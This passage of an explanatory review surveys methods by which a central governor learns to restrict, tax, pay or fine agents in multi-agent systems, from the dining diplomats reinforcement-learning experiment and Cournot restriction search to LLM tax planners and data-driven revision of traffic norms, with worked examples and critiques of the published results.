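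However, *δ*′ changes whenever an agent changes its behaviour. Suppose the exchange learns that blocking large sell orders during a fall keeps prices steady. The traders then learn to sell earlier, before the block applies, and the restriction stops working even though the exchange's own computers haven't changed. Oesterle and colleagues think agents' policies may stay nearly fixed in some safety-critical fields. A self-driving car, for instance, will probably need certification, and its behaviour could not then drift far from what the certifier approved. Traders have no such constraint, so their governor has to keep learning for as long as the market is open.

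### The dining diplomats

The 2022 experiment used a coordination game called the dining diplomats' problem. Diplomats sit in a circle, and at each step every diplomat plays one of *k* cards. Each diplomat can see only its own card and its two neighbours' cards.

The game has two reward functions. The local reward gives a diplomat 1 if its card matches both neighbours' cards, and 0 otherwise. The global reward is 1 if all the cards on the table match, and 0 otherwise. If five diplomats play 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the second diplomat gets a local reward of 1 and the other four get 0. The global reward is 0, the same as if no two neighbours matched.

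Oesterle and colleagues compared three types of system.

| System | Diplomats' reward | Governor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | Local | No governor |
| "Fully controlled" | Global | Global |
| Governed | Local | Global |

The diplomats and the governor learned by proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each size of game, the researchers ran every system ten times for 5 million steps. They measured success as the share of steps in which all the cards matched.

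| Size | Diplomats | Cards | Possible states | Ungoverned | "Fully controlled" | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5 | 3 | 243 | Fair | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Small | 10 | 5 | About 10 million | Had difficulty | Good | Good |
| Medium | 15 | 7 | About 5 trillion | No success | About half as good as governed | Best of the three |
| Large | 20 | 10 | 10²⁰ | No success | No success | More than 15–20% in four of ten runs |

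In the tiny game, the "fully controlled" governor allowed only one card for each observation. The governor in the governed system restricted slightly less. In the small game it sometimes left the diplomats only one card, but mostly two or three of the five. In the large game it forbade about half the cards.

The governor learned to leave the diplomats some choice, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. Oesterle and colleagues conclude that this happened because the diplomats' own decisions were more useful than central control. In their explanation, the governor sees the whole table and knows the goal but not which cards lead to it, while the diplomats can't see the whole table but know when they match their neighbours.

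### What made the governed system better

The governor can solve this game perfectly at every size by forbidding every card except the first, whatever anyone observes. The diplomats then have no choice, and all their cards match at every step. In the large game this rule would have scored 100 per cent, whereas the best governed runs scored around 20 per cent. Central control could therefore have done at least as well as autonomy, but the learning algorithm failed to find the right rule.

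It probably failed because success was so rare. If 20 diplomats each play one of ten cards at random, the chance that all the cards match is 1 in 10¹⁹. A learner could play for 5 million steps without receiving a reward, and so have nothing to learn from. Diplomats with the local reward start earning it much earlier, because three matching cards are enough. Once they have formed large matching groups, the governor has a realistic chance of a first success.

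The "fully controlled" governor had the same powers as the other governor, so it could also leave the diplomats a choice of cards, and in the medium game it did. Oesterle and colleagues report that the two systems ended up with roughly equal degrees of restriction. The systems differed in what the diplomats were rewarded for, so the experiment compares agents with a helpful reward to agents with a nearly useless one, and doesn't isolate the effect of freedom. The figure of about a half in the large game is also weak evidence that the governor had found a good balance, because a randomly initialised governor starts by forbidding about half the cards.

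The comparison with the ungoverned system is sounder because the diplomats had the same local reward with and without a governor. In the two larger games, they succeeded only with a governor.

However, the diplomats and the governor had almost the same goal. If every diplomat gets its local reward, all the cards match and the governor gets its reward too. On a stock exchange, a trader may profit from a price swing that the governor is meant to prevent, so a more skilled trader can make the governor's task harder. Oesterle and colleagues acknowledge that the objectives were strongly correlated and leave conflicting ones to future work. The simulation also prevented the diplomats from playing forbidden cards, so they always obeyed.

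The researchers also tried to make the governor restrict less by changing its reward to

*r*ᴳ − *αρ*,

where *α* is a constant and *ρ* the degree of restriction. Early in training the governor dropped nearly all its restrictions, and in some runs it later found new and more effective ones. But overall it did much worse, even on the original reward, and many runs never achieved a single success, including runs of the smaller games. This is what one would expect when success is rare. Until the first success, the penalty is the only thing that varies, so the governor learns to forbid nothing. A governor that wants to be lenient may do better to learn an effective restriction first and then test which parts of it it can remove.

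### Counting what agents do

In 2021, Pernpeintner published a simpler predecessor to the 2022 governor, and this earlier method became a chapter of Oesterle's thesis. Its governor counts how often each agent has taken each action in each state, and treats those past frequencies as probabilities for the next step.

1. For every combination of actions that the agents might take, it multiplies the agents' probabilities together and multiplies the result by the cost of the state that would follow.
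2. It adds up these expected costs. If the total is below a threshold, it stops.
3. Otherwise it finds the single action of a single agent that has the largest share of the total, forbids it, deletes every combination that contains it, and returns to step 2.

Doing nothing is always allowed.

The test used a simulated smart home. Two, three or five agents could each switch one device per step, choosing from the window, blinds, heating, lights and alarm. The governor's goal was to keep the heating off whenever the window was open. Without a governor, the heating was on with the window open about 25 per cent of the time. With one, violations fell substantially within 100 steps, whether the agents followed fixed habits or acted partly at random. The degree of restriction also fell over time, so the governor was learning to choose its bans more precisely. The improvement was smaller with more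 agents.

The thesis includes a proof that the remaining total never exceeds the threshold. It doesn't follow that the chance of a violation stays below the threshold, although Oesterle draws that conclusion for the case where the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose the heating is on and the window is closed. Agents 1 and 2 each open the window 30 per cent of the time and otherwise do nothing. Agent 3 switches the lights 95 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. The chance that somebody opens the window is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent.

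The governor attributes to each action every violation that occurs alongside it. This gives 30 per cent for each of the two window actions, but 0.95 × 51, or about 48 per cent, for agent 3's light switch, so the governor forbids agent 3 to touch the lights. The estimated remaining risk is 0.05 × 51, or about 2.6 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent threshold, so the governor stops there. But agent 3 now does nothing instead of switching the lights, and the other two agents can still open the window, so the real risk is still 51 per cent.

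The method goes wrong because it deletes the probability of a forbidden action, although the agent will do something else instead. Oesterle himself assumes that an agent's remaining actions keep their relative probabilities after a ban. A governor that applied this assumption after every ban, and chose the ban that lowered the risk most, would forbid agent 1 to open the window, cutting the risk to 30 per cent, and then forbid agent 2 to do so, cutting it to zero. The smart-home results suggest that the original method often works anyway, but an operator should not rely on its guarantee.

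The governor does not need to know the agents' goals, but it must know what every combination of actions does to the system and recognise each agent from one step to the next. *Governing Black-Box Agents in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems* (Pernpeintner, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt, 2021) points out that this makes the method feasible only for a fixed set of agents. A newcomer has no history, and the counts for one agent give no information about another. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 combinations, and ten have about 60 million. These limits led the Mannheim group to reinforcement learning.

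### Searching for the best restriction

Both methods so far assume a short list of actions. A producer deciding how much to sell can choose any quantity in a range, and Oesterle and Guni Sharon developed an exact search for such cases. The search starts with every action allowed and finds the equilibrium where the agents would settle, taking the worst one if there are several. For each action used in that equilibrium, it tries forbidding a small interval around the action and finds the worst equilibrium again. It continues until nothing is left to forbid, then returns the best restriction it has found. It can skip every restriction that leaves the worst equilibrium's actions available, since such a restriction cannot improve the outcome.

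One test used the Cournot game, a classic economic model. Two producers choose quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂, each unit costs 12 to make, and the price is 120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. Without restrictions, each produces 36 and earns 36 × (48 − 12) = 1,296. If neither may produce more than 27, each earns 27 × (66 − 12) = 1,458, which is 12.5 per cent more.

In theory, it is enough to forbid the quantities between 27 and 54, a quarter of the range from 0 to 108. A producer that raised its output to 54 while the other stayed at 27 would still earn 1,458, and one that produced more would earn less. The search found almost exactly this improvement and degree of restriction across 191 versions of the game. The number of restrictions it had to examine grew with the square of the range, although in the worst case it could grow exponentially. The search also came close to the theoretical best on a version of Braess's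 network in which drivers could split their traffic between routes.

Oesterle calls the producers' combined profit "social welfare", but the buyers are not agents in this game. The restriction raises the price they pay from 48 to 66. The governor has in effect organised and enforced a cartel, because its objective did not include the buyers' welfare. A learning governor will find such solutions whenever its objective allows them, so the choice of objective needs as much scrutiny as the algorithm.

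The exact search is also the least suited to black boxes, because the governor must know the agents' payoffs to work out where they would settle under each restriction. The thesis demonstrates a way around this on a small scale. A governor watched two producers until their quantities settled, estimated the price and cost figures from what it saw, and then imposed a restriction that raised both producers' profits. This worked because the governor already knew the producers were playing a Cournot game and only had to estimate the figures.

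### A governor that learned which road to close

Another experiment in the thesis applied reinforcement learning to traffic on a five-road network with the same layout as Braess's. The drivers always took the route that was fastest at the time, and the governor used current travel times to decide which roads to open. It learned by deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to predict the long-term reward of each option. Nobody told it that closing a road could shorten travel times. Over 500,000 steps, in five runs, it learned to close the link between the two junctions most of the time, and the average travel time fell from about 17 to about 15, the best possible for this network.

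The result is encouraging because the governor needed no payoffs and no model of the drivers, but the case was easy. The drivers followed a fixed rule and never learned, so the governor's environment didn't change. And if at least one route must remain open, five roads allow only 15 combinations of open and closed. A city could have tried each for 1,000 steps and chosen the best after 15,000 steps. Trying every combination becomes impractical with 50 roads, but the experiment doesn't show how well the learner would do on a network that large.

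### Learning what to charge

A governor can also learn through taxes and payments. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a tax planner and a population of simulated workers at the same time. Because each side kept changing the other's environment, they had to introduce the difficulties in stages to keep training stable. In a simple one-step economy, the planner found the tax policy that economic theory recommends. In richer simulations, where workers moved about and specialised in different jobs, it achieved a better trade-off between equality and productivity than the existing tax rules they compared it with, even though the workers learned to game the taxes. The diplomats had no reason to game anything, so this is better evidence that a governor can keep learning when its agents resist.

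Unlike a real government, the planner could try any number of taxes on its workers, because they were simulated. Later theoretical work studies what a governor can achieve by paying agents it did not build.

Payments are especially useful when agents could settle into either a good pattern or a bad one. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned policies, gives the example of a renewable shared stock, such as fish. Users may all limit their catch or all take too much, and a planner can use incentives to move them towards restraint. The same problem arises when prices fall on an exchange and each program must decide whether to keep its offers open.

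Suppose there are two such programs. If both stay in the market, each gains 10. A program that withdraws gets 0, and one that stays alone loses 50. There are two equilibria, one where both stay and one where both withdraw. The exchange now promises 51 to any program that stays while the other withdraws. Staying alone then brings 51 − 50 = 1 instead of the 0 from withdrawing, so staying is the better choice whatever the other program does. Once both programs have learned to stay, the exchange pays nothing because neither is staying alone.

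*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. The governor pays agents a small bonus for the desired action and compensates them for losses caused by others that have not yet adopted it. The method works on any agents whose average best-in-hindsight regret (the simpler of the two measures in the pricing audits) approaches zero, and the governor does not need to know how they learn.

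Zhang and colleagues prove that the governor's total budget must grow with time. The agents' average regret must shrink, but their total regret may keep growing, so over enough rounds they can ignore any fixed sum. The average payment per round can still fall towards zero. In simple games it falls in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. In games with several moves, if the governor sees only the moves actually made, the same cut takes 100 million times as many rounds, and the governor must also be able to make ever larger single payments.

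### Discovering preferences by paying

The 2023 method mostly assumes that the governor knows the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed that assumption. The governor cannot reliably measure the strength of an agent's preference by raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it, because a learning agent reacts to its whole history as well as to today's payment. If it has done unusually well in the past, it can behave arbitrarily for a long time and still have no regret.

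Their solution is to keep lowering the payment for whatever the agent does. With *m* actions, the governor starts by paying 1 for each. After every round it sets

**p**ₜ₊₁ = Π(**p**ₜ − *η***x**ₜ).

Here **p**ₜ lists the payments for the actions, **x**ₜ lists the probabilities with which the agent chose them, and *η* is a small step size. Π adjusts the result so that every payment stays between 0 and 2 and the average stays at 1. Payments for popular actions therefore fall and the others rise, until the agent no longer favours any action.

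Suppose an agent values action *a* at 0.4 more than action *b*. The payments will average about 0.8 for *a* and 1.2 for *b*, because that difference cancels the preference. The governor can therefore infer the preference from the payments without knowing anything about the agent's algorithm. It learns only the differences in value between actions, which is enough to predict the agent's choices.

With several agents, each agent's preferences may depend on what the others do. The governor therefore studies one agent at a time. It tells each of the others which action to take, pays them 2 for obeying (more than they could gain by disobeying), and repeats this for every combination of their actions. Once it knows every agent's preferences, it can calculate the best outcome that payments can sustain and steer the agents to it. Its average result, after deducting the payments, approaches the best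 that any governor could achieve against such agents.

This partly answers the Mannheim objection that nobody can know how much a penalty matters to a black box. The governor can measure this as long as the agent responds to payments. If an agent ignored payments and always chose *a*, the payments would move to 0 for *a* and 2 for *b*. That would imply a preference of 2, but the method assumes that no preference exceeds 1, so the governor would notice that something was wrong.

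Measuring the agents' preferences is expensive because, in each round of the learning phase, the governor pays each agent about as much as the agent could have at stake. The number of rounds grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. It also grows with the number of combinations of actions, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method that learns all the preferences can avoid this. Five diplomats with three cards each have 243 combinations, which is manageable, but twenty diplomats with ten cards each have 10²⁰, which no budget would cover. The researchers leave open whether a governor could steer agents well while learning only some of their preferences. Their results are theorems, and they report no experiment on agents that have reasons to mislead the governor.

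### A language model as tax planner

Oesterle's thesis includes the speculative idea that language models might learn to write and improve rules for agents in ordinary language. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to taxes. They simulated 100 workers with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and gave each a biography based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punished success. Each worker chose how many hours to work. Another copy of the model acted as planner and set the tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation divided the revenue equally among the workers.

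The planner's and workers' instructions contained a record of what they had tried and how well it had worked, which they used to choose what to try next. Their underlying networks did not change. The planner aimed to maximize the workers' total satisfaction, with more weight on those who earned less.

The planner's taxes scored 93 per cent higher on this measure than the actual US tax brackets. A conventional search that made small changes to the planner's solution raised this to 114 per cent, so the planner had found most of the available improvement. When workers had enough time to adjust between changes, the planner needed only 23 to 47 revisions to reach 90 per cent of the best achievable score.

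The planner had instructions both to explore new rates and to settle on the best rates it had found. In a shorter version of the experiment, it scored 85 per cent with both instructions, 78 per cent without the instruction to explore, and 63 per cent without the instruction to settle. Such a planner seems more likely to abandon a good policy than to fail to find one.

The workers were more cooperative than real agents would be. Their instructions included hints, for example that working less had reduced their satisfaction, so they should work more. The planner also received a summary of how satisfied the workers were, which a governor of black boxes can't observe. Such a governor would have to rely on incomes and hours, or ask the agents and risk being misled. Karten and colleagues add that they tested only one model and that the workers' skills never changed.

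In another version, workers could vote each year for the planner. With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and kept their own satisfaction high, while the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Letting agents choose their governor therefore does not ensure that it governs in the interest of all of them.

### The cost of learning

The methods given the least information about the agents need the most experience. The exact search needs no trials but requires the payoffs. The counting method learned within 100 steps but had to be given the effect of every combination of actions. The 2022 governor was given neither kind of information and took 5 million steps.

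This many steps would be hard to accept on a live system. An exchange would need 58 days of continuous trading to complete 5 million steps if it changed its restrictions every second, and more than 13,000 years if it changed them once a day. The road-closing governor's 500,000 steps would take a city almost 1,400 years if drivers had one day to get used to each change. Oesterle recognises that a governor can judge a restriction only after the agents have adapted to it, so it gets far fewer useful observations than reinforcement learning normally requires.

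A governor that starts with a random policy blocks about half of all actions, and traders would leave long before it improved. Allowing everything at first avoids this but gives no protection until the governor has learned something. Oesterle concludes that a governor of real agents needs an acceptable policy from the start.

In practice, the governor therefore does most of its learning in a simulation, where failures waste only computing time. How well it then works depends on how realistic the simulated agents are. If the simulated traders never look for loopholes, the governor will be unprepared for real traders that do, and the owners of black-box agents have no obligation to supply realistic copies. An exchange can reduce this risk by using the simulation to find a handful of promising restrictions, say five, and then trying each on the real market for a month, which would take five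 months in total.

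## Learning written norms and penalties from records of behaviour

A governor trained by reinforcement learning stores its policy in a neural network. A trader whose order it blocks can't look up the reason, and doesn't find out which orders are allowed until about to send one. If the norm is written down, such as "no more than 100 orders a second", the trader can design a program that complies and can complain if the exchange applies the norm wrongly. The developer of a language-model agent can copy the norm into the agent's instructions. A short written norm can't distinguish as many situations as a network can, but a governor can still use its records to improve the norm, by adjusting the fine for breaking it or rewriting the text.

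### Adjusting the fine

*Norm Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions with Multiple Goals* (Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2006) uses a genetic algorithm to adjust fines. In the simulation, ten cars at a junction had to give way to the right and give way to oncoming cars before turning left. Each car started with 40 points, lost some for every violation and left the road when it had none. The algorithm tested ten pairs of fines, bred new pairs from the best ones, and repeated this for 15 generations. Its objective was few collisions and few offences. Cars obeyed half the time, or 70 per cent of the time if the fine was above a threshold. The algorithm chose fines of 14 and 11 for a population with a threshold of 5, 15 and 12 for a threshold of 10, and 15 and 15 for a threshold of 14. All of these fines exceed the thresholds, but fines of 6 would have worked equally well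 in the first population. The objective did not favour lower fines, so a governor meant to avoid excessive penalties needs an objective that penalises high fines. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Self-adaptation in Autonomic Electronic Institutions through Case-Based Reasoning*, reuses solutions from similar earlier cases when the population changes.

The genetic algorithm needed 750 simulation runs for each population, partly because it learned how well a pair of fines had worked but not why. The Utrecht researchers tried to reduce the number of trials by recording whether the system did better when agents obeyed the norm or when they broke it.

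They stored this information in a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of the variables pointing to it. In the 2019 ring-road study, Dell'Anna and colleagues used three kinds of variable:

- context: whether traffic was light or heavy, and whether there was an obstacle on the road
- the norm: whether drivers obeyed or violated the speed limit
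- objectives: whether trips were short, and whether few cars had halted.

Arrows ran from the context to the norm and the objectives, and from the norm to the objectives. The governor filled in the tables from what it observed as the cars drove.

For each context, the tables give the probability of meeting the objectives when drivers obey the norm, *p*ₒ, and when they violate it, *p*ᵥ. If *v* is the violation rate, the overall probability of success is

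*P* = (1 − *v*) · *p*ₒ + *v* · *p*ᵥ.

Suppose *p*ₒ is 0.9, *p*ᵥ is 0.5 and *v* is 0.6. Then *P* is 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. The governor's target is 0.8, so it has to change the fine. Dell'Anna and colleagues offer two strategies for doing so.

The first, called "synergy", determines only whether to raise or lower the fine. Obedience is associated with success here, so the governor raises the fine to the nearest level it has not yet tried. If violations were associated with success, it would lower the fine.

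The second, called "sensitivity", also estimates the size of the change. The violation rate must change by

(0.8 − *P*) / (*p*ᵥ − *p*ₒ) = 0.14 / (−0.4) = −0.35,

which means a fall from 60 to 25 per cent. The governor then picks the fine expected to bring violations closest to that level. In the earlier mixed population, if agents violate when the fine equals their limit, a fine of 3 leaves 30 per cent with a reason to violate and a fine of 4 leaves none, so the governor picks 3. If all of those 30 per cent do violate, the probability of success is 0.78. That is just below the target, and the governor has to revise the fine again.

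This last step is the one that needs the agents' preferences, which a governor of black boxes can at best estimate.

An earlier version of the network, in Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz's *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, was for norms imposed as hard restrictions and did not use preferences. It also recorded what happened when a norm was switched off. The governor looks first at the context in which the system fails most often, and applies these rules to a norm in force there:

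1. If the system does better without the norm, switch it off or weaken it.
2. If the norm helps but the system does better when agents violate it, weaken it.
3. If the system does better when agents obey and its failures are mostly due to violations, strengthen or replace the norm.
4. If it fails mostly while agents are obeying, leave the norm alone or strengthen it.

In the example, a city could choose one of 12 sets of traffic norms for each of four combinations of weather and time of day. That makes 20,736 possible plans, too many for the city to try them all.

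### How much the network helped

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested their strategies on the ring road, where the fines had 256 possible settings, in six scenarios that combined two speed limits with three mixes of drivers. On average, the sensitivity strategy found a setting that met the target after 5.0 steps and the synergy strategy after 14.7. Three comparison methods, which ignored what the network had learned and searched among settings near the current one, took 31, 36 and 209 steps.

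Those comparison methods were poor because good settings were often far from the starting point. A governor could instead try the settings in random order. If *K* of the 256 settings meet the target, this takes 257/(*K* + 1) attempts on average. The table compares that figure with the published results for five of the six scenarios.

| Speed limit | Drivers | Settings that meet the target | Random order | Synergy | Sensitivity |
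|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | Evenly mixed | 73 | 3.5 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 m/s | Evenly mixed | 17 | 14.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 m/s | Mostly cautious | 10 | 23.4 | 50.0 | 14.1 |
| 8 m/s | Mostly cautious | 49 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 m/s | Mostly fast and rich | 65 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Over these five scenarios, random order would take about 10 attempts, while the synergy strategy took 15 steps and the sensitivity strategy took 5. The published step counts include returns to earlier settings, which slightly disadvantages the two strategies. Even so, the sensitivity strategy seems to have roughly halved the number of trials, a much smaller gain than the published comparison suggests. The synergy strategy, which uses only the direction of the change, was sometimes worse than random order.

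### Rewriting the norm

Sometimes the text of the norm is at fault. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, describe a 10-kilometre road on which cars must stay below 15 km/h or pay €10,000. The operator's objective is that no car should spend more than 35 minutes on the road. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so every driver who obeys the norm defeats its purpose. The operator could cut the fine to €5 and hope that drivers speed, but it would do better to change the norm. It can weaken any of the norm's three parts:

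- The condition: the limit could apply only in heavy traffic.
- The forbidden state: the operator could raise the limit to 20 km/h, at which the trip takes 30 minutes.
- The deadline: the limit could end at the halfway point. The first half then takes 20 minutes, and a driver who does the second half at 20 km/h or more arrives in time.

The opposite changes strengthen a norm so that it forbids more. A revision can also forbid some things that were allowed while allowing some that were forbidden, which the Utrecht researchers call an alteration.

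In 2022, Dell'Anna and colleagues automated these changes in a method called Data-Driven Norm Revision. It does not require the agents' preferences or any theory of how the norm affects the objective. It needs only traces, each labelled good or bad for the objective by a person or a program. The method treats a norm as a classifier, which ought to forbid the bad traces and permit the good ones. Its accuracy is

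(good traces permitted + bad traces forbidden) / all traces.

Suppose a highway operator wants low emissions and labels four journeys by their measured emissions. The current norm forbids driving faster than 70 km/h from kilometre 2 until kilometre 7. The table shows how this norm and two revisions classify the journeys, with speeds in km/h.

| Journey | Top speed, km 1 | Top speed, km 2–6 | Label | Current norm: 70 from km 2 | Revision 1: 90 from km 2 | Revision 2: 90 from km 1 |
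|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 65 | Good | Permitted (right) | Permitted (right) | Permitted (right) |
| B | 120 | 68 | Bad | Permitted (wrong) | Permitted (wrong) | Forbidden (right) |
| C | 80 | 85 | Good | Forbidden (wrong) | Permitted (right) | Permitted (right) |
| D | 100 | 110 | Bad | Forbidden (right) | Forbidden (right) | Forbidden (right) |
| Accuracy | | | | 50% | 75% | 100% |

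Raising the limit to 90 weakens the norm so that it no longer forbids journey C, but no weakening can make it forbid journey B. Starting the limit a kilometre earlier strengthens the norm, and with both changes it classifies every journey correctly.

The method finds such revisions in two stages. First, it generates candidates from features that occur in the records, ignoring the labels. Journey B, for instance, exceeded 70 in kilometre 1, before the norm applied, which suggests adding kilometre 1 to the condition. Journey D reached 110, which suggests forbidding only some higher range of speeds. Second, it calculates the accuracy of each candidate and keeps the best, or the original norm if none is better.

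### Why it doesn't look for a perfect norm

Ideally, the governor would find a norm that classifies every trace correctly. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) proved that finding one is NP-complete, as is finding a useful social law. A computer can easily check a proposed norm by reading through the traces, but there may be an enormous number of norms to check. If the traces contain *k* different states, the condition, the forbidden state and the deadline can each be any set of those states, which gives 8^*k* combinations, or about 10¹⁸ for 20 states.

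The proof starts from a standard NP-complete logic puzzle, in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. A clause lists a required value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its required value. Dell'Anna and colleagues translate the puzzle into traces. Each variable becomes a pair of states, and making it true or false corresponds to choosing which of the two states ends the prohibition. Each clause becomes a good trace with three such states in the middle, and the norm permits that trace only if at least one of them ends the prohibition. A fast method for finding perfect norms would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

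Finding the smallest change that makes an existing norm perfect is also NP-complete. A governor might prefer a small change because people have already accepted the existing norm.

For some records, no perfect norm exists. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a good trace with states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and a bad trace with *s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, which no norm made up of a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline can tell apart. On an exchange, the bad trace might come from a program that places the same large order twice before cancelling, and the good trace from one that places it once. The exchange would have to add a count of orders to its records before it could write a norm that distinguishes them.

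The 2022 method avoids exponential computation by examining only revisions fairly close to the current norm. In the experiments, it used at most eight recorded speeds or positions at a time and at most 1,024 combinations for each part of the norm. It can therefore miss a good norm far from the current one. Suppose the current limit is 10 km/h and the best limit is between 30 and 40. The eight nearest recorded speeds might stop at 24, so the method would not examine a limit of 30. Repeating the revision brought no further improvement in the experiments.

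### The highway simulation

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 10-kilometre highway with equal numbers of cars and trucks. Three-quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it and drove as fast as they could. A journey counted as good if the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams a second and the trip took less than 450 seconds, which requires an average speed of more than 80 km/h. They ran the simulation 100 times, each time with a different, randomly chosen speed norm. Each run produced 1,500 journeys, which the method then used to revise the norm.

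| Norm | Accuracy | Bad journeys permitted | Good journeys forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 44% | 3% |
| Weakened | 56% | 44% | Under 1% |
| Strengthened | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Altered | 78% | 18% | 4% |

All figures are percentages of all journeys, averaged over the 100 runs. The random norms were mostly too lax, so weakening them achieved little. Candidates picked at random were right only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, less often than the original norms, so choosing the most accurate candidate mattered a great deal.

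These figures come from the same journeys that the method used to revise the norms. When Dell'Anna and colleagues held back a quarter of the journeys for testing, the altered norms were 78 per cent accurate, but the drivers in those journeys had been driving under the same original norm. They then tested the altered norms on journeys from a simulation with no norm in force, and accuracy fell to 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the original norms. The median was 62 per cent for the altered norms and 61 for the originals, so the average gain came mainly from a minority of norms that improved a lot. The paper's conclusion and a later summary by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, both give average improvements of about 30 and 13 per cent, but the detailed results show gains of 24 and 9 percentage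 points.

The researchers also revised two norms together, a speed limit and a minimum distance between vehicles, either by revising each separately or by searching for the best pair. Their score for a pair gives full marks for a bad journey only if it violates both norms, and by that standard searching for a pair has advantages. But a governor usually penalises a driver who breaks either norm, and the group's own complexity paper requires a bad trace to violate only at least one norm of a set. If violating either norm is enough, the published counts favour separate revision, which classified 80 per cent of journeys correctly, compared with 74 per cent for the best pair and 51 per cent for the original norms. Of 1,500 journeys, the best pair wrongly forbade about 38 good ones, compared with 92 under separate revision, but it permitted 355 bad ones, compared with 207. A governor should therefore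 choose a score that matches the way it enforces its norms.

### When the records point the wrong way

The larger problem is that all the records come from agents subject to the old norm, so a new norm can classify past journeys very accurately and still make future ones worse.

Suppose the limit on the highway is 40 km/h for the whole 10 kilometres, and a journey is good if it takes less than 450 seconds with low emissions. Out of 100 drivers, 75 obey the limit and drive at between 35 and 40 km/h. They take at least 15 minutes, so all of their journeys are bad. The other 25 ignore the limit. Fifteen of them stay below 100 km/h and have good journeys, while ten drive faster and have bad ones because of their emissions.

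| Limit | Bad journeys forbidden | Good journeys permitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 85 | 0 | 85% |
| 40 km/h (current) | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 km/h | 10 | 15 | 25% |

The most accurate of these limits is 30 km/h, because it forbids all the slow journeys. Norms of this type can only forbid speeds above some figure, so the only way to classify a slow driver as a violator is to lower the limit. If the operator adopted this limit, obedient drivers would need at least 20 minutes instead of 15. A limit of 100 would probably let most of them arrive in time, but the records contain no journeys by obedient drivers under such a limit.

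Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that if a very strict limit makes everyone drive very slowly, the records contain only bad journeys by obedient drivers. The method can then only produce stricter norms, even though the designer may need a weaker one. Their results suggest that something similar happened in the experiment. In at least one of the 100 runs, alteration raised accuracy by 88 percentage points. The ranges they report imply that the revised norm in that run forbade at least 70 per cent of the recorded journeys. The random norms had limits as low as 10 km/h, so strict limits may well have caused many of the bad journeys.

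The Bayesian method has a related weakness. Drivers on the ring road can speed only when the road ahead is clear, and trips on a clear road are short anyway. Speeding would therefore correlate with success even if it did not improve traffic. Separating light from heavy traffic removes only part of this correlation, because jams also form and clear while the number of cars stays the same.

The sensitivity formula also assumes that *p*ₒ and *p*ᵥ stay constant when the violation rate changes. If they did, success would rise or fall steadily with violations, and the target could never require a violation rate that was neither too high nor too low. The target did require such a rate on the ring road with mostly cautious drivers and the low limit, which may be one reason why the strategy took longest in that scenario.

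Real agents may also respond to a new norm by doing something that isn't in the records. If an exchange finds that crashes tend to follow sell orders of more than 10,000 shares and forbids such orders, a program can send ten smaller ones instead. Traders had no reason to do this under the old norm, so the records would contain no sign of it. The simulated drivers couldn't invent such workarounds, because they only obeyed or ignored the speed limit.

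Labels can mislead too. A traffic jam is a property of the whole road, yet the method needs a label for every journey. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that inconsistent labels may be tolerable. If the same truck journey occurs ten times and coincides with a jam only once, a norm that forbids it is right once and wrong nine times, so the method will tend to reject that norm. Repeated records would not correct the labels if an exchange labelled every program that traded during a crash as bad, because programs that step in to buy when prices collapse would be labelled bad nearly every time.

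The governor could learn what the records can't show by enforcing the revised norm and measuring whether the share of good journeys, its actual goal, rises. In the example above, a few days at 30 km/h would show that trips had become longer, and a few days at 100 km/h would produce the missing journeys by obedient drivers. Dell'Anna and colleagues recommend collecting data under several norms, and possibly under none, but leave the repeated cycle of revising, enforcing and measuring to future work.

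Some governors can't safely go a day without norms. An exchange that limits programs to 100 orders a second could draw lots each morning to set that day's limit at 90, 100 or 110. Because the limit is chosen at random, it doesn't depend on how calm the market is, and over many days the exchange could compare price movements under the three limits. It would have to publish the limit before trading opens, which is easy to do with a written norm.

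## Testing enforcement on language-model agents

A governor can tell how much enforcement reduces violations only by comparing three conditions: no norm, a norm that it only states, and a norm that it also enforces. Counting the agents that comply doesn't show why they do. Suppose 30 per cent of the agents on a marketplace used to break a norm, and 10 per cent still do after the marketplace has published it and begun to fine offenders. If publishing the norm alone would have cut violations to 12 per cent, the fines account for only 2 points of the 20-point drop.

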